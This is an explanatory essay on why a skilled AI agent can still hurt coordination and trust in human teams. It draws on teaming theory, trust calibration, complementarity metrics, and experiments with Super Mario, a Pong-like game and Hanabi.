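# Why a capable AI agent can still harm coordination and trust in a human team

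## What a team needs from a member besides skill

In human-AI teaming, one or more people and one or more AI agents pursue a shared goal and depend on each other, which is roughly how *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines it. An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and acts with some autonomy, such as a robot, a chatbot or a game-playing program. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies of such teams, excluding studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. The distinction matters because an agent, unlike a spreadsheet, acts by itself, so its partners have to take its actions into account.

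An agent can do its own part better than a person would and still leave the team with a worse result, or with members who trust it or each other less. Picking an agent by how well it does its job seems natural, but it can miss these effects. In the nine cases below, mostly experiments, the agent's skill can be distinguished from the team's outcome.

### When output depends on a partner

Individual competence is how well an agent does its part of a task alone or with copies of itself. Team performance is how well the whole team does the shared task. If four people stuff envelopes in four separate rooms, team performance is the sum of what each gets done, and replacing the slowest with someone faster can only help. In most teamwork, however, the members are interdependent, meaning that what one gets done depends on what another does. They then have to coordinate, which means fitting what they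 do, and where and when they do it, to the actions of others.

*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) gives the example of Bob and Steve, who are cleaning adjacent rooms. Bob plugs in the vacuum cleaner, moves the furniture and leaves to answer the phone. Steve sees the vacuum cleaner sitting idle, unplugs it and takes it next door. Even if both are excellent cleaners, the two rooms take longer than they should.

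In a hypothetical example, two people at one bench each pack six parcels an hour. A robot arm that packs eight an hour replaces one of them. The remaining packer cannot tell which order the arm will take next, waits while it blocks the tape, and reopens some of its parcels to check them, so her output falls from six to three. The team now packs 11 parcels an hour instead of 12, even though the arm packs a third more than the person it replaced.

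The accounting is simple:

change in team output = new member's gain − partners' loss − joint loss

Here the gain is 8 − 6 = 2, the partner's loss is 6 − 3 = 3 and the joint loss is zero, so the net change is 2 − 3 − 0 = −1. Joint loss is work that members did but the team cannot use because their actions clashed. If the packer and the arm both pack the same order once an hour, each counts a parcel but only one can be sent, so the team's total drops to 10.

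The partners' loss is the total across everyone who stays on the team. The arm's advantage of two parcels disappears if one partner handles two fewer, or if four partners each handle half a parcel fewer, which is easy to miss when looking at each person separately. An agent that takes over the tedious part of a job may instead free its partners to do more, which makes the loss negative and the team's gain larger than the agent's own output would suggest. Part of the effect may also be spillover, which is an AI agent's effect on how people behave towards each other or on people who do not work with it.

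This accounting shows where a loss occurs but not why. It also requires output that can be credited to someone. When several members work on the same product, the practical approach is to compare whole teams with and without the agent.

A good team score does not prove that the members coordinated. In *Who Is Helping Whom*, state-of-the-art agents played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with human participants and with learned models of human players. The researchers measured how much each player's actions relied on the other's. This reliance was low across the teams, and a better score did not necessarily go with better teamwork, though earlier work had taken the agents' high scores as a sign of cooperation. An agent can apparently earn many of the points by working around its partner. The human study in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore uses only kitchen layouts in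 which solo routines do not bring a high score.

### What an automated team player has to do

The best-known list of requirements comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*. People who act jointly enter what they call a Basic Compact, a mostly tacit agreement to work together, to put the team's goals before their own short-term ones when necessary, and to repair misunderstandings. Drivers, for example, have such a compact about the rules of the road. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers know not to expect the usual behaviour. Team members must also be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain common ground.

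Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and they have to maintain it. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on the large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the technology did not show whether he had. Stefik describes a stove technician who spent several calls trying to diagnose a creosote problem before visiting and finding a fishing weight on the air damper. The customer had hung it there to stop a noise and had not mentioned it because nobody asked.

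Team members have a shared mental model when they understand the task and each other's roles in the same way. It lets a nurse hand over an instrument before the surgeon asks. Gonzalez and colleagues write that when members' models are incomplete or differ, people delegate the wrong things and coordination breaks down.

For an agent, Klein and colleagues turn all this into ten challenges. It has to:

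1. enter into the Basic Compact, which includes signalling when it cannot or will not do its part;
2. model what the others intend and how they are getting on, for instance whether someone is stuck;
3. be reasonably predictable, and able to predict others;
4. be directable, so that people can change what it does as priorities change;
5. make its state, capacities, intentions and next actions obvious;
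6. pick up the signals that others give, down to pauses and changes of pace;
7. negotiate goals when the situation shifts;
8. plan collaboratively, with every plan open to revision;
9. help manage attention, so that people notice what matters without drowning in messages;
10. help keep down the cost of coordinating, in time and effort.

Very little of this concerns skill at the task. The article's aviation examples show that a system can do its task well and still be a poor team member. Flight management systems, the most automated equipment on an airliner's flight deck, often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, automation can compensate without showing the crew that anything is wrong. The better it compensates, the longer the problem can stay hidden. The crew may learn of it only when the system nears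 its limits, and then they take over late and unprepared.

Legibility, which comes closest to the fifth challenge, is how easily a partner can read an agent's intention from its actions. It differs from predictability. Someone who always takes the shortest route is predictable to a colleague who knows where she is going. But if two doors lie in nearly the same direction, her first few steps give an onlooker little idea which one she wants. Curving slightly towards one door early on would be less efficient but more legible. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already reduced the matter to two properties that designers should build in from the start: people should be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently.

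The third challenge that Klein and colleagues describe involves a trade-off. Each time an agent adapts to its partner's way of working, its behaviour becomes harder to predict, even though an adaptive agent sounds like a better colleague. They suggest that operators may then become more reluctant to adapt in return. Adding alarms does not easily fix poor communication, because an alarm with a rigid threshold tends to go off too early and too often, or too late.

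The article is an argument based on field observation and earlier research. It includes no experiment measuring how much each failing harms a team, so its list is more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Parts of it are also dated. In 2004, a machine that could discuss goals with its user was a remote prospect, but language models now do this routinely. However, the article's argument about adaptability gives some reason to expect that these models are harder to predict than earlier machines.

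### Trust and reliance

People have to decide how much to depend on a partner even when they cannot fully see or understand what it is doing. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is needed only when someone cannot be sure what the agent will do and has something to lose.

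Reliance is acting on what an agent says or does. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the agent shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes an intention, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to turn it on, or may doubt it but leave it on because they are overworked and have no alternative. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted recommendations therefore measure different things, and one can change without the other.

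People can trust automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use overtrust for trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust for trust that falls short of it. The corresponding errors in behaviour are misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual capability.

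They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes how much a person trusts it. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the whole system. For example, a driver might rightly trust a car to keep its lane but not to handle roadworks.

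Making an agent more skilled therefore does not by itself improve how people rely on it. If a person's trust matched the old version's skill and stays the same after the upgrade, that person now trusts the agent too little. In the packing example, she keeps reopening parcels that no longer need checking. Trusting the agent too much would also harm the team, because bad parcels would get through.

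### How to score an agent, and a team

Developers often train an agent by self-play, in which it practices with copies of itself, and they may test it the same way. The agent may then learn conventions, arbitrary but shared rules for what an action or signal means, that people don't follow. Suppose two robots score 1 if they pass each other smoothly in a corridor and 0 if they block each other. Copies that train together may settle on keeping left and score 1 every time. If half the people it meets keep right, the same robot would average 0.5 with them, though it moves as well as before.

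Cross-play reveals this kind of failure by testing an agent with partners it did not meet in training. Even a high self-play score measures only individual competence. *Beyond Partner Diversity* uses self-play as one baseline, alongside methods that expose the agent to a more diverse set of partners.

For mixed teams, a common question is whether the combination beats what people or AI could do without each other. The complementarity ratio puts this as

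X_team / max(X_human, X_AI)

where X_team is the human-AI team's score, X_human the all-human score and X_AI the all-AI score. Above 1, the mixed team beats both. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) proposes such a ratio of means as a general test. A result above 1 comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people managed stock with a language model and a conventional optimisation algorithm. Averaged over three test instances, the full combination scored 0.5338, against 0.4842 for the better baseline, a ratio of about 1.10. The "human-only" baseline there also had the algorithm's help, so the comparison concerns what the person and the language model add to each other.

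A serious weakness of the ratio is that it can fall either because the team got worse or because the all-AI benchmark got better. If people score 50, the AI 60 and the team 72, the ratio is 1.2. It drops to 0.9 if the team's score falls to 54, but also if the team stays at 72 and a new model scores 80 alone. The supplement, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, reports a real example. On a task of editing food ingredients, people alone were right 17% of the time, the AI 75% and the two together 35%. The ratio is 0.47, even though people were about twice as accurate with the AI as without it. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether the AI could really have done the job alone.

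As models improve, the ratio has less room to rise above 1. When an AI scores 95 out of 100, even a perfect team cannot get above about 1.05. The supplement offers a correction that replaces an accuracy X with the odds X/(1 − X), so that small gains near the top count for more. The correction also lowers ratios that are already below 1 (the food example goes from 0.47 to 0.18). Readers still need all three scores to tell whether a lower ratio comes from a weaker team or a stronger benchmark.

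Members who make the same mistakes can do little to correct each other, which limits what a team can gain by pooling answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves that a team that combines its members' judgments by confidence can beat its better member only if the correlation between their errors stays below a threshold. The proof does not cover discussion that produces a new answer. The paper also reports that human-AI teams fail to outperform their best member in 70% of studies, but that figure doesn't show how many of those teams did worse than the people would have done alone.

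## A video game in which a better player made teams worse

In the packing example, a faster newcomer slowed the whole bench down. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) report a similar result with real teams in *Super Mario Meets AI*. In a laboratory experiment, they randomly placed automated co-workers in teams playing a video game. The AI played better than people did, but it lowered the teams' scores and increased coordination failures. Team trust and individual effort also fell.

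The paper's abstract states these results without figures. Bruce Kogut, who teaches at Columbia University, gave the main numbers in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review. His numbers match the direction of the effects in the abstract, but the exact size of the effects depends on his account.

### The game and the "laboratory firms"

Dash and Dine is a short game within *Super Mario Party* for the Nintendo Switch. Four characters have one minute to fetch the ingredients for recipes from tables in a shared kitchen. The researchers chose it because the score depends on coordination, beginners can learn it quickly, and its built-in computer-controlled player can take a person's place. That player was the AI in the experiment, so the AI was much simpler than a modern language model.

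Four people sat in one room in front of a large television. They formed two pairs, which together made up a "laboratory firm", a miniature organisation that economists create for research. Each player worked with a partner to collect ingredients, but also had to avoid crashing into the other pair's characters. Teams that performed well earned a bonus for all their members.

Everyone first played alone so that the researchers could measure individual skill. Kogut describes four one-minute solo rounds, whereas *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) specifies four mini-games. The pairs then played six rounds of Dash and Dine and filled in a survey. Next, the researchers randomly assigned each firm to a condition. Under the plan, the AI would replace a player in a third of the firms, a new person would replace a player in another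 third, and the rest would carry on unchanged. Six more rounds and a second survey followed.

The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists record their experiments in advance, lists a planned sample of 240 people. Kogut gives a figure of 110 two-person teams, so the actual sample was close to the plan, at 220 people in 55 firms. If the researchers kept to an even three-way split, only about 18 firms received an AI.

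### How the gap opened and closed

When playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of the people outscored it, and even its worst rounds were better than those of 30% of people. Two average people should therefore collect about 12.8 ingredients together, and an average person with the AI about 13.9.

In the first round after the change, however, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Across all six rounds, the AI teams collected a total of three fewer ingredients on average, or about 24% of a single round's output of 12.8.

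It would be easy to conclude that the problem had gone away by the last round. But the AI teams had only drawn level with the unchanged teams, although one of their members was now a better player. The AI's advantage of 1.1 ingredients was still missing from the team's score. The accounting used for the packing bench gives a rough idea of how much the teams were losing, in ingredients per round:

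| Round after the change | Change in team output | AI's expected gain | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Second to fifth | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On this estimate, the losses fell by about half in six rounds but still cancelled out the AI's extra skill. The calculation assumes that solo scores carry over to a crowded kitchen, but an AI that collects 7.5 ingredients in an empty kitchen might collect far fewer when three people are in its way.

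### The pair next door

The other pair in the firm kept both its members, but its score also dropped in the first round after an AI joined the neighbouring pair. According to Kogut, the two pairs contributed equally to the firm's decline, so measuring only the pair with the AI would have missed half of it. Each pair lost about one ingredient, so the firm lost about two out of roughly 26.

This is a clear case of spillover, and the game's layout suggests how it happened. All four characters shared the same floor and tables. After six rounds, each player had probably learned roughly where the other three would go, and the AI moved differently. If it made one person swerve, that person became harder for everyone else to predict. Columbia Business School reports in its account of the study that people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often.

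Kogut compares this to an employee leaving a company and upsetting established ways of working. The neighbours may also have been distracted or discouraged by watching a machine take a person's seat. Either explanation could account for the drop in their score. A count of collisions for each pair would help tell them apart, since discouraged players would collect less without necessarily crashing more. Spillover doesn't require physical crowding, since an AI member can also change how students in a discussion group talk to each other.

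### Why skilled players lost nothing

The harm was greatest in low- and medium-skilled teams. Teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more ingredients after an AI joined them, and such players also coped better when the AI joined the pair next to them.

The weaker teams should have gained the most from the AI. It adds 2.5 ingredients a round when it replaces someone who collects five, but only 0.5 when it replaces someone who collects seven. The weaker teams did worse anyway, which suggests that the AI disrupted their remaining players much more.

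According to Columbia Business School's account, the routines of skilled teams seem to have made it easier for them to absorb an automated partner. This is hard to reconcile with the original theory of Perkowski and colleagues, who expected AI to be harder to introduce where people coordinated through unspoken routines than where they coordinated explicitly. To test this, they planned to keep some players with the same partner for the first six rounds, so that routines could form, and have others switch partners every round, so that they would need to talk more. If routines helped the skilled teams, then either the theory is wrong or the kind of routine matters a lot.

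A simpler possibility is that skilled players need less attention for their own controls and so have more left for watching the AI. The solo test measured how well people played, and the researchers could not assign skill at random, so the difference between skill groups fits either explanation.

Kogut advises managers to partner AI only with their most skilled workers. This result seems to be weak support for that advice. About 18 firms received an AI, so each skill group would contain only a handful of them, and being good at a video game is not the same as being good at adapting to a new colleague.

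### Trust and effort

Although the AI was the better player and the whole team shared the bonus, 84% of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates. Based on the two surveys, Kogut argues that the AI made teams less sociable, which then reduced motivation, effort and trust. Random assignment provides good evidence that introducing the AI changed people's attitudes, but weaker evidence for that chain of causes, because the researchers did not vary sociability separately. A person whose partner is replaced also loses someone to chat and laugh with, however skilled the replacement is.

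Participants were suspicious of the AI and became more so after playing with it. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because the AI was not helping most teams in the early rounds, however well it played alone. There was less reason for it by the last round, when the AI teams were scoring as well as the others. The second survey came after that round, so trust seems to have stayed low for at least a few minutes after the scores recovered.

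The fall in effort is harder to interpret. People became individually less productive once an AI was on their team, and some may have been trying less hard because a strong partner could earn the shared bonus for them. Recruiters have also put in less effort when they had accurate AI advice. But someone who keeps bumping into other characters also collects fewer ingredients, however hard they try. Survey answers about effort avoid this problem, although people who dislike their new partner may describe their own effort differently.

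### Would any newcomer have done the same?

Replacing a member breaks up a practised pair, whoever the replacement is. The 8% figure compares teams that received an AI with teams that changed nothing, so it combines the effect of having a newcomer with the effect of that newcomer being a machine. If teams with a new human had dropped by 5%, for example, only three percentage points would be due to the newcomer being an AI.

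The researchers saw this problem early. According to the AEA RCT Registry, they included new human players to find out whether the effects were unique to AI. Their first design had no unchanged teams for comparison, because every team was going to lose a member, but they added such a group in October 2019. The abstract of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that they randomised both automated players and "new hires". Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, also describes the experiment as involving AI agents and human newcomers.

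Harvard Business Review asked Kogut whether a new human would have caused the same drop. Kogut replied that losing a colleague disrupts routines and hurts performance, and that this happened in the experiment too, but that only the AI also disrupted the neighbouring pair. This is evidence that the AI's effect went beyond that of an ordinary newcomer. It doesn't show how much of the drop in the AI's own team a new human would have caused, and Kogut gave no separate figure for the teams that received a new human.

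A human newcomer to this kitchen can say "I'll take the left side", or notice that a neighbour is annoyed and move over. The game's built-in player can't talk with teammates like this, so the people had to do all the adapting. In Klein and colleagues' terms, it was hard to direct and did not negotiate. This would explain why the neighbours suffered only when the newcomer was an AI, but the researchers would have needed an AI that could talk to test this explanation.

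The loss in output seems to have been a temporary effect of adjusting to the AI. It shrank quickly, and after six minutes of play the AI teams had caught up with the unchanged teams. With more time, they might have overtaken those teams as people learned to work around the AI, or they might have stayed level. One final round of one minute is little evidence for either outcome.

Even a temporary dip can matter if it recurs. Kogut argues that a 4% dip is significant for a large company with several AI projects under way. A company that often replaces its agents might see a dip each time, particularly if the new version behaves differently from the old one. However, the six minutes can't be translated into weeks or months of office work. Office routines are more complicated and take longer to rebuild, but people there also have more time to learn and more ways to change what the agent does.

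### A Pong-like game with equally skilled partners

One way to remove the newcomer problem is to study teams that start with an AI, so that nobody has to leave. Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) did this at the University of Newcastle in Australia for *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*. They also gave the AI roughly the same skill as a person, so any difference between the teams should come mainly from how the partners worked together.

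The game, Team Spirit, resembles the arcade game Pong. Two players slide paddles along the screen to deflect falling balls, while also responding to occasional signals at its edges. The study compared 63 human pairs with 288 human-bot pairs. Participants played online and could not talk to each other. In one block, they played separately, each with balls of their own colour. In the other two, either player could hit any ball, and participants were told to work together in one block and to outscore the other player in the other. The number of balls per player ranged from one to nine.

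The researchers built three bots and tuned them to miss about as often as people did. One had learned by trial and error, and two calculated where and when the balls would arrive. On average, the human pairs' miss rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than the mixed pairs'. There was no difference at the lowest workload, when players needed little help, but there was a clear difference at every higher workload.

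Cooperating also helped human pairs much more than mixed pairs. When human pairs switched from competing to collaborating, their miss rate fell by 5.3 points. In mixed pairs it fell by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

To measure the cost of teamwork itself, Bennett and colleagues compared each pair with what its members could do separately:

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the two players' miss rates when playing separately, and p(AB) is their miss rate as a team. If the players act independently, a ball gets past them only when both would have missed it, so their expected miss rate is p(A) × p(B). If each misses 40% of balls alone, they should miss 16% together. If they actually miss 25%, C is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. A negative score means the team missed more often than two independent players would.

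Scores were negative for both human pairs and human-bot pairs, so teamwork hurt performance even when both partners were human. The loss was 0.055 greater on this scale when one partner was a bot.

Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, looked for an explanation in the paddle movements. Human pairs kept their paddles farther apart, especially when collaborating, and moved them less in step. Mixed pairs more often covered the same part of the screen, where the second paddle adds little. The distance between the paddles accounted for 31% to 39% of the variation in C within each type of team, while moving in step accounted for at most 18%. These are correlations, and pairs who are coping well with the game may simply find it easier to spread out.

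*The best team player*, the University of Newcastle's short summary of the research, attributes the human advantage to a better intuition for what a partner is doing. Bennett and colleagues similarly suggest that the bots mostly reacted to the balls and had no grasp of the team's strategy. One of the three bots deliberately kept away from the person's paddle during collaboration, yet it did no better than the others, so leaving a partner some room was apparently not enough. People may also need to see that the other player is responding to them before they will divide up the screen.

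Dislike of machines seems a less likely explanation. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an algorithm and others only that they would play with "another player", and this made no difference to performance. However, some in the second group may have guessed that they were playing with an algorithm.

The two groups of people differed, which weakens the comparison. The human pairs played first because the researchers used their results to tune the bots, and the people who later played with bots were seven years older on average (41.8 against 34.8). Older players may be slower at an arcade game, which would raise the mixed teams' miss rate whatever the bot did. The C score is less vulnerable to this problem than the raw miss rates because it compares each pair's performance with how its members performed separately.

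Team Spirit also demands little coordination. The paddles pass through each other, so a clumsy partner can waste effort but cannot block anyone the way the AI could in the Mario kitchen. A gap still appeared, which suggests that collisions are not the whole problem. The participants played for 27 minutes in total, several times longer than the Mario teams had with their new member, but Bennett and colleagues averaged the results over trials, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed as people got used to the bots or stayed the same.

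## A card game in which equal scores earned unequal trust

In the Mario kitchen, trust fell along with output, so people may have distrusted the AI simply because their team was doing worse. An experiment with the card game Hanabi comes closer to separating trust from performance. People played with two AI partners and trusted one much more than the other, although their scores with each did not detectably differ.

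### Why hints carry meaning beyond their words

In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. Players see their partner's cards but never their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

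On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card, which stays on the table if it is the next one its stack needs and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives;
- discard a card, which earns the team another hint;
- spend one of the team's hints (it starts with eight) to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

The game ends early if the team loses all its lives. Players may communicate only through hints, so they try to get as much as possible out of each one. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that one of her cards is green. The paper calls this grounded information, because it follows from the rules alone. But if she and her partner have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, she also knows she can safely play it.

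Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much this extra meaning matters in *The Convention Gap*. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If eight unseen cards still fit everything a player knows about a card in her hand, and three of them would be playable, the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. In 425 online games, human players' cards failed 5.3% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. Many of these players belong to a community that teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably depend on conventions less.

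People also read intentions into an AI's hints, whether or not the hints carry any. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older games in which people played with one of three AI agents. People played cards of similar literal risk with all three, at 38% to 41%. But these cards failed 14.4% of the time with an agent that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, and 34.4% with an agent that didn't. Two enthusiasts made over half of the human plays, though people who played with several of the agents showed the same contrast.

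### How self-play produces private conventions

Self-play can lead an agent to adopt any convention that its copies share, however odd. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left. The rules don't connect blue with that position, but the convention works perfectly between agents that share it.

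The SAD agent (short for Simplified Action Decoder), which learned Hanabi by trial and error in self-play, can play very badly with an unfamiliar partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 versions of it separately, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 24.0 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with each other. Leaving out the worst agent raised the 2.5 average only to 3.0.

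The agents were skilled, as the score of 24.0 shows, but they had learned different codes. In one pair, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as a signal to play its second card.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a much smaller game to explain what an agent should do instead. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. An agent that practises with copies of itself will never settle on the 0.9 lever, because it can always match its copies on a lever that pays more.

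With a stranger, the nine 1-point levers are a trap. If both players pick one of them at random, they match with a probability of only 1/9. The expected payoffs are:

arbitrary 1-point lever: 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11

distinctive lever, if both choose it: 1 × 0.9 = 0.90

The distinctive lever is worth about eight times as much, but only if the partner thinks of it too. Suppose the partner chooses it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. The distinctive lever pays 0.9q on average, and an arbitrary 1-point lever pays (1 − q)/9. The distinctive lever is therefore better whenever q is above about 0.11, so even a modest chance that the partner will choose it is enough.

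*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains the result by symmetry. The 1-point levers are interchangeable, so two strangers have no way to single out the same one, but they can both single out the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with that value. This assumes that the levers have no labels. If one of the 1-point levers were painted red, people might well both choose it.

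Other-Play is a training method that builds this reasoning into self-play. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so that one player's blue may be the other's red. In symbols, the agent learns to maximise the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies (their rules for choosing moves), and φ is a random relabelling of the colours. A convention that "blue" means "play your leftmost card" now fails, because the partner may see a different colour. Conventions based on numbers survive, since the stacks run from 1 to 5 and nobody can swap the numbers around. In practice, according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to name the number of a playable card to mean "play this".

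The best version of Other-Play also learned to predict which of its cards were playable. It averaged 22.1 points in cross-play, compared with 17.7 for agents trained on the prediction task without the shuffling. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent.

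Shuffling the colours does not remove every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works just as well after the shuffle, so training never penalised it.

### Other-Play against SmartBot

By 2021, Other-Play had the best cross-play score of any Hanabi agent, which made it a promising partner for people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared it with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated their partner after every game and compared the two at the end.

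Siu and colleagues found no detectable difference between people's scores with Other-Play and with SmartBot (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and even thought it was the better Hanabi player. Of the eight questions in the final survey, only the one about mental workload did not clearly favor either agent. The researchers had expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

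The p-value means that, if the agents were equal, chance would produce a score gap at least this large about 71% of the time. It does not prove that they are equal. If scores had a standard deviation of seven points, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about two points either way with 87 games per agent, so the experiment could easily miss a real one-point advantage. The luck of the deal adds to this noise, because some decks are much harder than others.

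Individual results give better evidence that people can prefer an agent they score worse with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. A fourth participant, who had the highest total across all six games, also scored better with Other-Play (68 against 54) and preferred SmartBot. These four people show that a higher score isn't always enough to win someone over, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

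One episode suggests that people were bothered when Other-Play didn't act on their hints. After it failed to act on several, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," and then, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Siu and colleagues report that some people found Other-Play mentally undemanding because they had given up on working with it. A low workload rating could therefore mean that the partnership was going smoothly or that the person had stopped trying.

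Under Lee and See's idea of specificity, a player can reasonably doubt that Other-Play will act on hints while accepting that it earns points in other ways. Unequal trust after similar scores therefore isn't necessarily poor calibration, even if trust should match what an agent can do. The final survey can't separate these two attitudes because players reported only which agent they trusted more. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed questionnaire that covers qualities such as reliability and responsiveness to direction, and tested it together with a second scale on 409 people.

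### Why experts were harsher

Siu and colleagues classified 19 participants as experts based on their self-rated experience. The experts judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. This is compatible with the Mario experiment, in which skilled players coped better with an AI partner. The Mario result concerned output, and the experts' Hanabi scores with Other-Play were not detectably worse than the novices'.

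Siu and colleagues suggest that experts usually recognise a familiar situation and know at once what to do, but can't do this with a partner they cannot predict. A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew SmartBot's conventions. Its programmer built in conventions that people commonly use, whereas Other-Play learned its own without training on human games. Someone new to Hanabi has few expectations that either agent could violate.

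This would also explain why we can learn little from the comparison about handwritten rules versus machine learning in general. A rule-based agent with strange conventions could annoy experts just as much.

### Scores and ratings with eight agents

Two agents are too few to find out what makes a good partner, so Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. The agents included SmartBot, Other-Play and RandomBot, a deliberately terrible partner that picks legal moves at random. Participants then rated their partner on six statements about matters such as trust, predictability and teamwork, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 35.

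A team's score was only weakly related to this teamwork rating. Scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings with RandomBot included (r = 0.35) and 4% without it (r = 0.20). Participants had good reason to care about the score, since they received a dollar for each point they averaged.

Participants in the larger study rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, without the clear preference for SmartBot seen earlier, possibly because most had little experience with Hanabi. Of the 241 participants, 148 rated their familiarity with the game below 4 out of 7. The novices in the earlier experiment had also rated the two agents about equally, so the preference for SmartBot may belong mainly to experienced players. However, the larger study also differed in that most participants played with no more than one of the two agents.

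Siu and colleagues draw a more surprising conclusion as well. They argue that an agent's scores with other AIs predict its teamwork rating better than its scores with people do. This depends heavily on which agents are in the comparison:

| Score used to predict the rating | r with RandomBot | r without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| With the human participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
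| With separately trained agents of the same type | – | 0.23 |
| With unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |

With RandomBot excluded, self-play scores predict ratings slightly worse than human-AI scores do. The 0.23 is slightly higher than the 0.20, but it covers only the five learned agents because rule-based programs have no separately trained versions. Scores with unrelated AIs hardly predict ratings. Other-Play and another learned agent, Any-Play, scored highest on that measure but received low ratings.

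The large number of participants also makes these correlations look more solid than they are. Each agent has just one average self-play score, however many people rate it. Without RandomBot, the analysis compares only seven agents, and any other difference between the popular and unpopular ones could produce the same pattern. Adding twenty agents would help with this far more than adding a thousand participants.

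### Moves that look plainly wrong

People may judge a partner by its blunders, since points explain so little. Siu and colleagues counted moves that were worse than an obvious alternative, such as discarding a card that the agent had enough information to know was playable. They estimate that making this mistake on one more turn in every hundred lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35.

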